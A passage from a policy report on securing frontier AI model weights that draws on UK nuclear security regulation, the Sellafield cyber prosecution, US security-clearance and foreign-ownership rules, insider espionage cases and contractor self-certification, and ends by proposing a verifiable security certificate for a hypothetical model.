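ONR had promised the industry an independent review of the principles. It gave the contract to Templar Executives, a security consultancy, in July 2022, more than five years after the change. ONR asked Templar to compare British practice with practice abroad, judge whether the approach was effective, and assess whether ONR and the industry had enough skilled people to make it work. Templar delivered its report in 2023. ONR said the review had found many areas of good practice and reflected positively on how the regulator had introduced the principles.

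Lancaster University, which supplied nuclear specialists for the work, confirms in *Independent Review of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's Security Assessment Principles* that the report is confidential. Outsiders therefore have only ONR's summary of a report on ONR's own policy, and that summary omits the recommendations. When Templar won the contract, its chief executive said in an announcement by ONR (2022) that the firm had carried out audits and given strategic advice in the nuclear sector for many years. Its experience as a supplier probably helped it understand the plans, but also makes its favourable verdict slightly less persuasive.

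While both reviews were under way, the company running Britain's largest nuclear site was breaking its own approved plan.

### The Sellafield prosecution

Sellafield, in north-west England, holds the world's largest stockpile of plutonium and much of Britain's nuclear waste. A state-owned company, Sellafield Ltd, runs it. In March 2024 ONR (2024) announced that it would prosecute the company over information security between 2019 and early 2023, the first prosecution under the 2003 regulations. The company pleaded guilty in June to three offences, described in ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024). It had failed to ensure adequate protection of sensitive nuclear information on its network. It had also failed to arrange the annual health checks by an authorised tester that its plan promised, both for its office computers and for the systems that run equipment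 on the site.

In October 2024 the court fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in costs. ONR said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The company and the government denied a December 2023 Guardian report that groups linked to Russia and China had hacked the site. But an ONR inspector noted in 2023 that a successful ransomware attack could disrupt important work to make the site safer, and that computer operations might take up to 18 months to return to normal.

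Sellafield's staff, contractors and regulator all knew about the problems. Staff had noted that the company could lose important data through a phishing email or a malicious insider. Atos, a subcontractor, found 75 per cent of the site's servers vulnerable to attack, according to ITPro's *A “disaster waiting to happen”*. ONR's barrister told the court that the regulator had been pointing out weaknesses for years, and that the company's IT provider had also given it guidance. IENE's *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks* (2024), which reproduces the Financial Times report of the hearing, says that in April 2022 a subcontractor emailed himself 4,000 documents, 13 of them marked "official sensitive", and nothing flagged the transfer. Sellafield replied that most were his personal files and that no official sensitive information was lost.

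ONR knew that security was poor but wrongly believed that the company was measuring how poor through the annual checks. Martin, in *Sellafield, UK's largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings*, reports that the company had assured the regulator that it was carrying them out. In late 2022 ONR asked for independent testing, and the testers found weaknesses that could let hackers into the network.

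It is hard to tell what made Sellafield improve. At sentencing, ONR said that new leaders and extra resources had brought progress over the previous year, so some of the improvement came before the fine. The Guardian's reports and the notice of prosecution came in the same period, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the new leaders. Computer Weekly's *Watchdog approves Sellafield physical security, but warns about cyber* reports that after the fine, ONR returned the site to routine attention for physical security but kept it under "significantly enhanced attention" for cyber security.

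The Sellafield case is weak evidence against outcome-focused regulation. Two of the three offences involved simple annual tests, which a prescriptive regulator would also have ordered and the company could still have skipped and misreported. ONR's larger failures were that it did not check whether the tests had taken place and that it let known problems continue for four years. The judge blamed the industry's difficulty in recruiting qualified staff, which neither more flexible nor stricter rules would have solved.

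However, the charges reveal a weakness in outcome rules. ONR could easily show that the company had missed an annual test, but proving that protection was not "adequate" is much harder. Because Sellafield pleaded guilty, the court did not have to decide what the word meant. A dutyholder that expected trouble would have a reason to fill its plan with general promises and avoid dates and numbers. ONR's best chance to prevent this is before approval, when it can still refuse a vague plan.

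### Flexibility and its costs

According to Lancaster University's account of the review, outcome rules allow flexibility and innovation, but the main problem is that companies' submissions are hard to judge. Without a checklist to show both sides in advance what will pass, the dutyholder has to guess what will satisfy the regulator, and the inspector has to decide whether an unfamiliar design is as good as a familiar one. Two competent inspectors might disagree about, for example, whether constant monitoring can replace a locked room.

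ONR uses written guidance to keep its judgements consistent. In 2017 the principles came with 32 assessment guides totalling 526 pages. Small sites with few security staff found it hard to produce a plan in proportion to their risks, so ONR wrote a guide for smaller dutyholders, which lists questions to answer and documents that might serve as evidence. ONR says that the guide is not a template and that following it does not guarantee approval. A cautious small company will probably still work through it as a checklist, without knowing whether its plan will be approved.

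The same thing seems to have happened on a larger scale in nuclear safety, which Britain has regulated by outcomes for longer. An independent taskforce commissioned by the prime minister found the regulatory system too complex and called for a review of guidance to "restore a genuinely non-prescriptive system". In July 2026, ONR opened a consultation on revised safety principles, with publication due in December (Nuclear Industry Association, 2026). ONR modelled its security principles on the safety principles, but the two sets are separate, and security has changed less. ONR was still using the 2022 edition of the security principles in July 2025, when it reissued its guide for smaller dutyholders with an updated list of threats and fuller statements of what it expects. An undated ONR web page lists that guide as withdrawn pending review, which may refer to the earlier issue.

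As guidance grows each year, outcome-based rules can become prescriptive again. Inspectors want a firm standard to judge against, and companies want to know what will pass, so both have a reason to treat measures that were accepted before as requirements.

### Outcome rules for AI developers

Outcome rules would work better for developers than detailed prescription, but a new regulator should not rely on outcome rules alone. Suppose a regulator required the developer of Alder, the hypothetical Category I model, to ensure that nobody acting alone could take a usable copy of its weights. The developer could use isolated servers and two-person approval, or it could encrypt the weights everywhere except inside chips that cannot export them. If better chips came out, the developer could switch to them and update its plan without waiting for officials to rewrite a rule.

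The regulator would need a way to keep up with such changes, and ONR's system for ranking them could help. Moving Alder's weights to a new data centre or giving a new team access would need approval, but replacing a firewall with a similar one would not. ONR also expects a valid plan to be in place before the risk exists. For weights, this would mean approving the plan before training starts.

An AI developer would find it harder than a nuclear site to prove that its protection works, because a single unknown flaw can reduce the time that a piece of software delays an attacker from weeks to seconds. The Security Assessment Principles recommend repeated performance tests under realistic conditions for functions that are difficult to analyse, such as searches by guards. A developer could run equivalent tests by hiring skilled attackers, and its plan should then record what they were not allowed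 to try. The results would be weaker evidence than the test data for a nuclear site's barriers, but much better evidence than a written policy.

Lack of experience would be a more serious difficulty. ONR had years of practice at judging safety by outcomes, and the nuclear companies had been under formal security regulation for fourteen years. A new AI regulator would start with few inspectors who had assessed the protection of weights. Developers would know far more about their own systems than the people approving the plans, and could win arguments even when they were wrong. The time needed to write a plan would matter much less, since even 600 hours is only about 15 weeks' work for one person.

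The regulator could therefore start with a few fixed requirements and set outcomes for everything else, much as Britain kept its rules on vetting. These requirements could include two-person approval for copying weights and a yearly attack by outside testers, who should report directly to the regulator as well as to the developer. That reporting arrangement would have exposed the missing checks at Sellafield within about a year. Repeated advice achieved little there, so the regulator should also decide in advance how long it will let a known weakness continue before it takes formal action.

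Plans for protecting weights would have to stay secret, as nuclear security plans do. But before Sellafield was prosecuted, the chief nuclear inspector disclosed in a public annual report that the site was under enhanced attention for cyber security. An AI regulator could similarly publish the level of attention each developer is under without revealing any particular weakness. Disclosing that a developer is under enhanced attention might encourage thieves to try harder, so the regulator might have to delay publication until the developer had fixed the worst faults.

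## Clearing the company and its staff before access

Britain requires staff vetting even under its outcome-focused rules, and the American system for classified information is stricter. Under the NISP, a contractor gets no access to classified information until the government has examined its owners, its senior managers and each employee who will handle the material. These checks are fairly good at keeping out people with a troubling past, but they have done much less to stop employees who passed them and later copied secrets, which is how an insider would steal model weights.

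### How a company gets its clearance

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for a clearance, and cannot apply on its own behalf. It must also have a legitimate government reason to see classified information, be organised under American law, operate in the United States and have a record of lawful business dealings.

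Three people at the company must hold personal clearances. The senior management official is responsible for the site's security and certifies it each year. A facility security officer manages security daily, and an insider threat official gathers information suggesting that an employee may be a threat. The government can require other managers and directors to get clearances. Instead of getting a director cleared, the company can formally exclude them by recording that they will have no access to classified information and cannot affect how the company handles it.

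The clearance lets the company's staff work with classified information, but the company needs separate approval to store any on its premises. The clearance stays in force until the government ends it, so the company has to report a change of ownership, new senior managers or an approaching bankruptcy. DCSA aims to vet a company and its foreign ties within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90 per cent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest.

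A developer's own weights would have no natural sponsor, because the government has not asked the company to hold them. A regulator would need a different trigger for clearance, such as a plan to train a Category I model. The requirement for named officials would be easier to carry over. It would give an inspector specific people to question and make it harder for a developer to blame a lapse on a committee.

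### Foreign owners and lenders

Officials also look for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct it in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work, even if the interest has never used that power. The company reports its foreign ties on a form. Officials then consider how sensitive the information is, whether the foreign country has a record of spying on the United States, and whether the company has been in trouble for transferring technology without permission.

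A company under FOCI can still get a clearance if it accepts a suitable remedy, which depends mainly on how much power the foreign owner has:

| Foreign owner's position | Possible remedy | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Too few shares to elect a director | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder and certifies each year that it has no access |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American joins the board as an outside director |
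| Effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board, and the most sensitive information usually requires a finding that access serves the national interest |
| Effective control, with the owner giving up its vote | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans vote the shares, and the owner may keep a veto over matters such as a sale or merger |

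Under every arrangement except the board resolution, the company sets up a permanent security committee of its board, and the government meets with that committee at least once a year. The government can also require separate networks and email servers. If the influence comes from a foreign lender or a big customer, the company may have to renegotiate the loan or find other income.

These rules would suit developers better than most of the NISP. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared RAND's list of measures for protecting weights with five existing security frameworks and found no explicit standard for vetting investors. The FOCI rules could supply much of that standard. If a foreign state fund held 3 per cent of a developer's shares and had no board seat, a board resolution might be enough. If the same fund were financing the data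 centre that held the weights, the regulator would have reason to ask for more. It would need to find out whether an investor could get access to the weights or weaken their protection, for example by pressing the company to spend less on security. Several leading developers have raised money from Gulf state funds, so they would probably resist rules that made such investors nervous.

### How a person gets a clearance

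The company decides which employees need classified information for their work. It must keep their number to a minimum and may not build a reserve of cleared staff. Each candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and crimes. The company checks original proof of citizenship and submits fingerprints. It may review the questionnaire for completeness, but cannot use the answers for anything else.

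Government investigators check these answers against records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people who know the candidate. A government adjudicator then weighs the results under 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, money troubles and past carelessness with secrets. A candidate who passes signs a non-disclosure agreement. The employee may then see only the secrets at their clearance level that their job requires, a condition known as need-to-know. The company decides which secrets those are.

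ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, published average waiting times that DCSA gave to an industry advisory committee in 2026. The table adds prices from October 2026, which DCSA (2025) set out in its catalogue for defence customers:

| Contractor's employee, first clearance | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
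| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |
| Standard price, with adjudication | $735 | $6,240 |

A Secret clearance for someone with ties abroad can cost $2,781, including $990 for international checks and $1,056 for an extra interview. Top Secret vetting for 60 people would cost about $374,000, which would hardly matter to a developer. The eight-month wait would be a much bigger problem for a company that releases several models a year.

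Waiting times may be getting shorter. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, covers April to June 2026. Investigations for high-risk positions, including those that need Top Secret clearances, took 82 days on average across the government, down from 108 the quarter before. The target is 45 days. Older figures look better but aren't comparable, because officials used to report only the fastest 90 per cent of cases.

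Some of the statistics also conflict. That report's chart shows 121,000 investigations waiting at DCSA, while the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter. GAO has described similar earlier problems. In 2023 an inspector general found that several intelligence organisations had not accurately recorded how long their clearances took. Anyone promising developers quick service should probably expect real waits to be longer than the official ones.

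The council estimates that about 80 per cent of people being vetted start work after a preliminary check, though only about half of agencies supplied data. For classified work, the government can grant temporary access for up to a year if nothing bad has turned up, but only to citizens. DCSA hopes that AI will shorten the process. An official quoted in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. Vetting contractors' staff still takes well over six months on average.

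### Checks that continue after hiring

Until recently, the government reinvestigated cleared people every few years. A person who ran into debt or trouble with the police just after one investigation might not face another for five years. DCSA stopped taking requests for most of these reinvestigations in June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting, which automatically searches criminal, financial and terrorism records. It is also phasing contractors' staff into Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file.

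About 984,000 contractor employees are in continuous vetting according to ClearanceJobs, or 948,000 according to ExecutiveGov, which is roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled. The system produces more alerts than DCSA can easily handle. The number of alerts waiting for further investigation tripled in three months, from 9,000 to 27,000. Industry representatives complained to DCSA that they could not reliably predict how long an alert would take to resolve. While cases are open, some of the people concerned remain in trusted positions, and others may be unable to move to a new contract.

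Colleagues notice much that databases miss, so contractors have to report adverse information about cleared employees, such as signs of unreliability, and any attempt by an outsider to get secrets from those employees. They must not report rumours. Courts have protected companies from defamation claims over reports that the rules require, which gives companies less reason to withhold them.

The nuclear weapons complex watches its staff more closely. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons or have access to Category I material. They need a Q authorisation first. Each year a supervisor, a doctor, a psychologist and security staff consider whether each person is still fit for the job. Those covered also take random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor with concerns about someone can take them off sensitive work at once and establish the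 facts later. Commercial reactors have a lighter programme of background checks, psychological assessment, drug testing and training staff to spot worrying behaviour. These programmes can catch problems unrelated to disloyalty, such as a drinking habit or a breakdown after a divorce.

Nuclear sites also limit what a trusted person can do alone. Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must be present for certain work, and each has to know enough to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. For weights, the second approver would need the skill to read the script that moves the file and enough time to do so, because an engineer who approves fifty requests a day is unlikely to notice a bad one.

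### Four failures among cleared staff

The best-documented failure in the investigations themselves involved USIS, once the largest private company doing background checks for the US government. In 2014 the Justice Department accused it of passing off at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete between 2008 and 2012, about 40 per cent of its cases, to collect payment sooner. Quality control failed because USIS reviewed its own work before delivering it. Federal employees took over the final review in 2014, and the government later ended the company's contracts. USIS's parent company settled the case in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it. Developers that hire vetting firms could have the same problem if they pay by the case and never repeat a sample of the checks.

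USIS had also investigated Aaron Alexis, who shot dead 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. Alexis held a Secret clearance and worked for a subcontractor. The 2007 investigation missed that an earlier arrest in Seattle had involved a gun. The later failure to report his condition was probably more serious. A few weeks before the attack, Alexis told police that people were following him and sending vibrations into his body. His employer knew about his behaviour and briefly withdrew his access, but restored it without telling the government. Official reviews called for better access to police records and for the automated checks that became continuous vetting. Those checks could still miss a case like this one, where mainly an employer and a local police force knew the important facts.

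Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), had passed his checks too. USIS carried out his reinvestigation in 2011, which officials later criticised as incomplete. A better investigation might have raised doubts, but Snowden had no record of spying to uncover. The larger failure was that, as a systems administrator, he could reach far more than his work required. In 2012 and 2013 he copied a huge number of documents and carried them out without anyone stopping him. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, describes the agency's response in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The NSA began to require two authorised people for high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. It also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and carried out independent audits.

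These changes took a long time to have much effect. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems. That August, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking classified material home from various agencies for about twenty years. Agents found papers in his house and car and about 50 terabytes of digital data, not all of it classified. That is the size of 32 copies of Kimi K3's weights. Martin had kept his clearance throughout, and the searches at the door and the monitoring of copying had repeatedly failed to stop him. His employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, which had also employed Snowden, hired a former FBI director to review its security. Government reforms that came specifically from his case are harder to identify.

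### What a clearance cannot do

A clearance is a judgement about a person, based mostly on their past conduct. Vetting can reveal debts, lies and suspicious foreign contacts, but not a decision that someone has not yet made. Continuous vetting detects a later change in intentions only if it leaves a trace in a database. A clearance also does not affect what an employee's account can read, how much it can copy or whether the file can leave the building. A hacker who steals a cleared employee's password gets the same access as the employee without being vetted.

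The risk that an insider will try to steal a model's weights depends heavily on how many people have access. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 employees can copy the weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one tries is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Vetting that halved each person's chance of trying would reduce that probability to 63 per cent. Cutting access to 20 people would reduce it to 2 per cent, even without vetting. A two-person rule would reduce the danger further, because a thief would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

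Real risks are harder to estimate, and a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit the 20 people who still had access, so vetting is worthwhile for a small group. But a developer that sought clearances for thousands of employees without reducing their access would be misdirecting its effort.

### Espionage at AI developers

According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic warned in the papers for its share listing that it had been and would continue to be the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that states or competitors might pressure staff after they joined. Government clearance procedures deal fairly well with false identities, because someone inspects original documents and takes fingerprints. A developer could do much of this itself by meeting every new employee in person. Pressure on existing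 staff is harder to deal with, particularly when it falls on their relatives abroad.

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows the limits of a check at hiring. Ding joined the company in 2019. In 2022 he began copying confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account, while developing ties with Chinese technology companies. He pasted the contents into a notes program and saved them as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A background check when he was hired would have taken place three years before the copying began. Pasting files into notes would not have worked for a terabyte of weights, but it worked well for designs, and a developer's research secrets are more like designs than weights.

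*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) covers an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI, which Constantin describes as a bug in a meeting room. Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton that the case showed why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. A microphone can pick up research plans or the name of someone worth recruiting, but not a file of weights. Need-to-know would limit the damage if people discussed the most sensitive work only in certain rooms and only with colleagues who needed to hear it.

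Developers have started to work this way. According to Constantin, OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates its public and private meeting rooms. Meta's superintelligence laboratory is in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its staff, and says it vets employees strictly.

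Unlike most technology companies, former intelligence officers know how foreign services approach their targets. However, they cannot bring the government's files with them. A developer's own investigators can check a degree certificate or phone a previous employer, but they have no way to learn that a candidate's former roommate works for a foreign intelligence service.

### Government vetting for private companies

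Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help developers vet staff. It could extend full security clearances to people in sensitive roles, even without a classified contract. It could investigate people without granting a clearance, tell the developer about any risks and let the developer decide. Or developers could send names to an agency, which would check them against security databases and answer pass or fail.

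Full clearances are the most thorough option and would include continuous vetting, but candidates must be US citizens. Under the NISP, a non-citizen can get limited access only in rare cases when the government urgently needs an unusual skill and no suitable citizen is available. That access never extends to Top Secret information. AI Frontiers reports that, by some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. That figure includes researchers working outside the United States, and some of those inside it have become citizens, so it overstates how many employees a citizenship rule would exclude. The rule would still exclude many good employees, some of whom might take their knowledge to a rival abroad.

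An investigation without a clearance could cover foreign nationals, though DCSA would need new authority to do it. Investigators may also have trouble checking someone's early life in a country whose government will not cooperate. The developer would then have to decide how much to trust someone the government had found very little about.

Checking names against government records is the quickest option and has been tried elsewhere. American chemical plants once had to screen staff against a terrorism watchlist, and Mitch and colleagues note that this found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Port workers undergo identity, criminal and terrorism checks. In screening for spies, a pass would mean only that the government had nothing on file under that name. An applicant using a stolen identity could pass easily, so the check would also need fingerprints or a reliable inspection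 of documents.

All three options would sometimes harm innocent people. Suppose a check catches half of would-be thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 2,000 employees, of whom two intend to steal, it would catch one thief and flag about 20 honest people. Many of the 20 would probably have family abroad. Contractors' employees can appeal if the government denies them a clearance, and a developer's staff would need a similar right, especially if the agency told them only "fail". A rule should also bar treating public criticism of the employer as a security risk, because a developer could otherwise use vetting to get rid of staff who complained about its safety practices.

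Full vetting would be much less of a burden if only a few people needed it. AI Frontiers reports that Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, agrees with Brundage that most work at developers requires no direct access to the weights. If the developer of Alder, the hypothetical Category I model, could limit such access to 60 people, the government could investigate all of them, foreigners included. At the same 1 per cent error rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of them on average. A new engineer could start other work at once and receive access to the weights when the investigation finished. Everyone else would need a firm identity check and an account that could not copy the weights.

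## The contractor's self-inspection and the senior official's certificate

DCSA reviews well under half of its cleared facilities in a typical year, so contractors must check themselves most of the time. The NISPOM requires a formal self-inspection at least once a year and a signed certificate from the senior management official. Contractors report accidents fairly well but are poor judges of their own weaknesses, and many have claimed to follow security rules they were breaking. An AI developer's certificate would therefore be useful only if an inspector could prove when its statements were false.

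### What the official signs

Section 117.7 of the NISPOM, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, sets out the duties. The contractor must continuously review its security programme. The formal self-inspection covers its classified work, information and computer systems, its insider threat programme and the general state of its security. If employees write new documents based on classified ones, the inspection also checks how they classified a sample of the new documents.

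The contractor then writes a report on the inspection, its findings and how it resolved them. It has to keep the report until DCSA has finished its next security review, so that inspectors can compare it with what they find. In the meantime, the senior management official certifies four things to DCSA in writing each year:

- the company has carried out a self-inspection;
- the other key managers have heard the results;
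- the company has taken appropriate corrective action;
- management fully supports the security programme at the site.

The rule requires an inspection of sufficient scope and depth, but the official does not have to certify that the inspection met that standard or that the site is secure. If the staff looked at very little and found nothing wrong, the official could sign without lying.

The official must also stay fully informed about the site's classified work and remain accountable for running the site, "without delegating that accountability to a subordinate manager". The official can delegate the work itself, and the facility security officer normally runs the self-inspection. The rule doesn't include a reason for the ban, but a likely one is that accountability should stay with someone who controls money and deadlines. Suppose the security officer finds that a classified computer needs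 replacing, which costs $200,000 and stops work for three weeks. The security officer probably can't approve the spending or the delay. If the security officer were the one accountable, the senior official, who can approve both, could claim not to have known about the problem.

### A self-inspection from start to finish

DCSA's *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2021) turns the rule into checklists. It also has sections on risk and findings, and an appendix of questions for employees. The checklists contain about 170 questions before the section on computer systems, including 14 on intrusion alarms. The person inspecting answers yes, no or not applicable, and can note under each question how the company meets the requirement.

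A hypothetical radar company has 90 employees, 35 of them with clearances, one classified contract and one classified computer in an alarmed room. The security officer begins by establishing what the company holds, who might want it and which checklists apply. The company has no subcontractors, so the officer can mark the subcontractor checklist "not applicable". The alarm questions deserve more time, and the officer answers them by setting off the alarm and timing the response.

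The officer next interviews employees. *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2013), an earlier edition of the handbook, spends several pages on these interviews. The officer asks cleared engineers to show how they lock up at night, because almost everyone would say yes if asked whether they do. Uncleared staff are worth interviewing too, because a receptionist who finds a secret document in the printer needs to recognise the markings and know whom to call.

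The officer also traces the contract from beginning to end by reading the government's classification instructions, checking who has access, and following a document from its arrival, through the reports engineers based on it, to its destruction. In doing so, the officer discovers that an engineer who left the project in March can still log in to the classified computer in September.

Deleting the account takes a minute, but it takes longer to find out that it was still there because nobody tells the security officer when staff change projects. The officer adds a step to the transfer form, names the person responsible for it and arranges to check a month later that it is working. All of this goes into the report. The officer then briefs the senior management official and the other key managers, and the official signs the certificate.

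A proper self-inspection might take a week. A careless officer could tick "yes" for every item on the checklists in an afternoon, and DCSA would receive the same certificate.

### What inspectors find afterwards

DCSA staff say they see a good deal of careless self-inspection. GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of the agency's regional staff in spring 2025. In six groups, participants said that inadequate self-inspections usually pointed to security problems. Some described forms that companies had clearly "pencil whipped", meaning filled in without checking anything. Another participant asked a five-person company about its insider threat programme and was told, "we look at each other and that's it".

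Participants in eight groups stressed the importance of visiting sites in person, and one estimated that visits revealed 90 per cent of departures from the rules. When visits resumed after the pandemic, inspectors found that companies had neglected software updates. These are the opinions of people who wanted more colleagues to share the work, and GAO did not measure how often self-inspections fail. But DCSA's records give these opinions some support. Of the 1,032 vulnerabilities open in September 2025, the largest category, with 231, was procedures, which includes contractors' own security reviews.

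Contractors do better at reporting incidents that have already happened. DCSA documented 815 security violations in the 2025 financial year, and contractors reported most of them. The typical case was a data spill, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. Several people usually know about a spill, including anyone who received the information, so covering it up is risky. A weakness that nobody has exploited is much easier to overlook or ignore. An AI developer would likewise probably report a stolen laptop that held model weights, but might not mention that 300 people could copy the weights whenever they liked.

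### Unchecked promises about cyber security

The Defense Department relied even more heavily on contractors' word that they were protecting sensitive but unclassified information, such as many technical drawings. This information falls outside the NISP. Companies that held it on their own networks had to follow a federal cybersecurity standard, NIST SP 800-171, and promised to do so when they bid for contracts.

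The department's inspector general checked whether they were keeping that promise. DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reports deficiencies at all nine companies assessed from a sample of 26. These included weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication, unfixed software flaws and employees with more access than their duties required. One contractor had let classified information spill onto a commercial cloud service and a webmail server, where it stayed unprotected for almost two years because neither the company nor the defence agency concerned acted promptly.

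The auditors did not choose the companies at random, so the result cannot show how common such failings were. But if only half of all contractors had been deficient, a random sample of nine would have had a 1 in 512 chance of all being deficient. The department could not have known the true rate either, because its contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance before or after awarding a contract and did not always know which contractors held the information.

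The department tightened the rules in stages. From late 2020, contracting officers had to verify that companies had implemented the standard, and companies had to file a score from at least a self-assessment. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) points out that the new rule did not apply to existing contracts unless the department extended them.

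The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to go further. At its lowest level, companies assess themselves every year. The middle level requires either a self-assessment or an outside assessment, depending on the contract, and government assessors assess companies at the highest level. At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company has implemented all the requirements and will maintain them. This affirmation is stronger than the NISP certificate because it is about the protection itself, and an inspector who found a missing control could show that it was false.

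Without outside checks, the government learns little even from this affirmation. At a public meeting on the NISP in May 2025, someone asked how many companies complied with CMMC and got no answer. At the next meeting, in March 2026, an official replied that nobody tracked the number, because companies attested to the lowest level themselves and the higher levels were not yet compulsory (ISOO, *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026*, 2026).

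Outside assessments were due to become compulsory for many contractors on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended the requirement in July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites government research suggesting that it would drive many companies out of defence work, and an estimated cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the Pentagon probably also acted because businesses were struggling to meet standards that already applied to them. If so, it suspended the outside checks partly because many companies would have failed them.

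Self-assessments remain in force (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*), but their quality is doubtful. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys in which contractors had become more confident of their compliance while their ability to prove it lagged. The surveys came from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell compliance products and services and so benefit from making the problem look serious.

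More than half of the contractors who answered the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a reformed programme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

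### Paying for false statements

The government can also punish false statements. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

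The case of MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, shows how wrong a company's own score can be. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 for its compliance with the federal standard, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

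Two months later, Raytheon, its parent RTX and the buyer of one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements on 29 contracts and subcontracts. Georgia Tech's research corporation settled for $875,000 that September. The government alleged, among other things, that the corporation had filed a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist.

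Insiders started all three cases. The law can therefore work without government inspectors, but only if someone at the company knows the truth and is willing to report it. It is also slow; MORSECORP's false score stood for 29 months.

### Operation Torch

DCSA is considering giving "contractor personnel" more of the tasks in a security review through a pilot called Operation Torch, according to GAO. It is unclear whom GAO means. GAO generally uses "contractor" in its report for the companies under inspection and their employees, in which case companies would take over part of their own review. But GAO discusses the pilot alongside a DCSA oversight centre staffed by 11 civil servants and 47 contractors, so the phrase could also mean workers whom DCSA hires.

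Hired inspectors can be as independent as civil servants if DCSA pays them and checks a sample of their work. A company's own staff will be less independent, however honest they are, because the company decides their pay and promotion.

DCSA planned to review the pilot in the summer of 2026. When GAO updated its findings that August, it described several steps the Defense Department had taken on related problems but did not mention Operation Torch. No results appear to be public, so it is too early to cite the pilot as a success or a failure.

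Since January 2026, DCSA has let companies that follow its procedures approve their own open storage areas, which are rooms secure enough for classified material to be kept outside a safe. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) also record a complaint from industry that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months. Self-approval is a reasonable answer to such delays for a room, because an inspector can examine the walls and locks at the next visit. It would be riskier for a system holding model weights, because a thief could copy them before that visit and leave the system looking unchanged.

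### A certificate for model weights

A developer's executive could sign a much more useful certificate than the NISP's. Here is what one might contain for Alder, the hypothetical Category I model, with the checks that an inspector could make:

| Statement | How an inspector could disprove it |
|---|---|
| On 1 March, 60 named employees and 14 automated accounts could read Alder's weights. | Compare the list with the system's actual permissions. Try to open a test file from an account that is not on it. |
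| Nobody has copied the weights this year without a second person's approval. | Match the copying logs against the approvals. Search storage for copies missing from the logs. |
| The servers holding the weights cannot send out more than one megabyte per second. | Send out dummy data and time it. |
| Outside testers attacked the system in January, and four of the faults they found remain open. | Get the report directly from the testers. |
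| We know of no theft or attempted theft. | Search incident records for alerts that the company did not report. |
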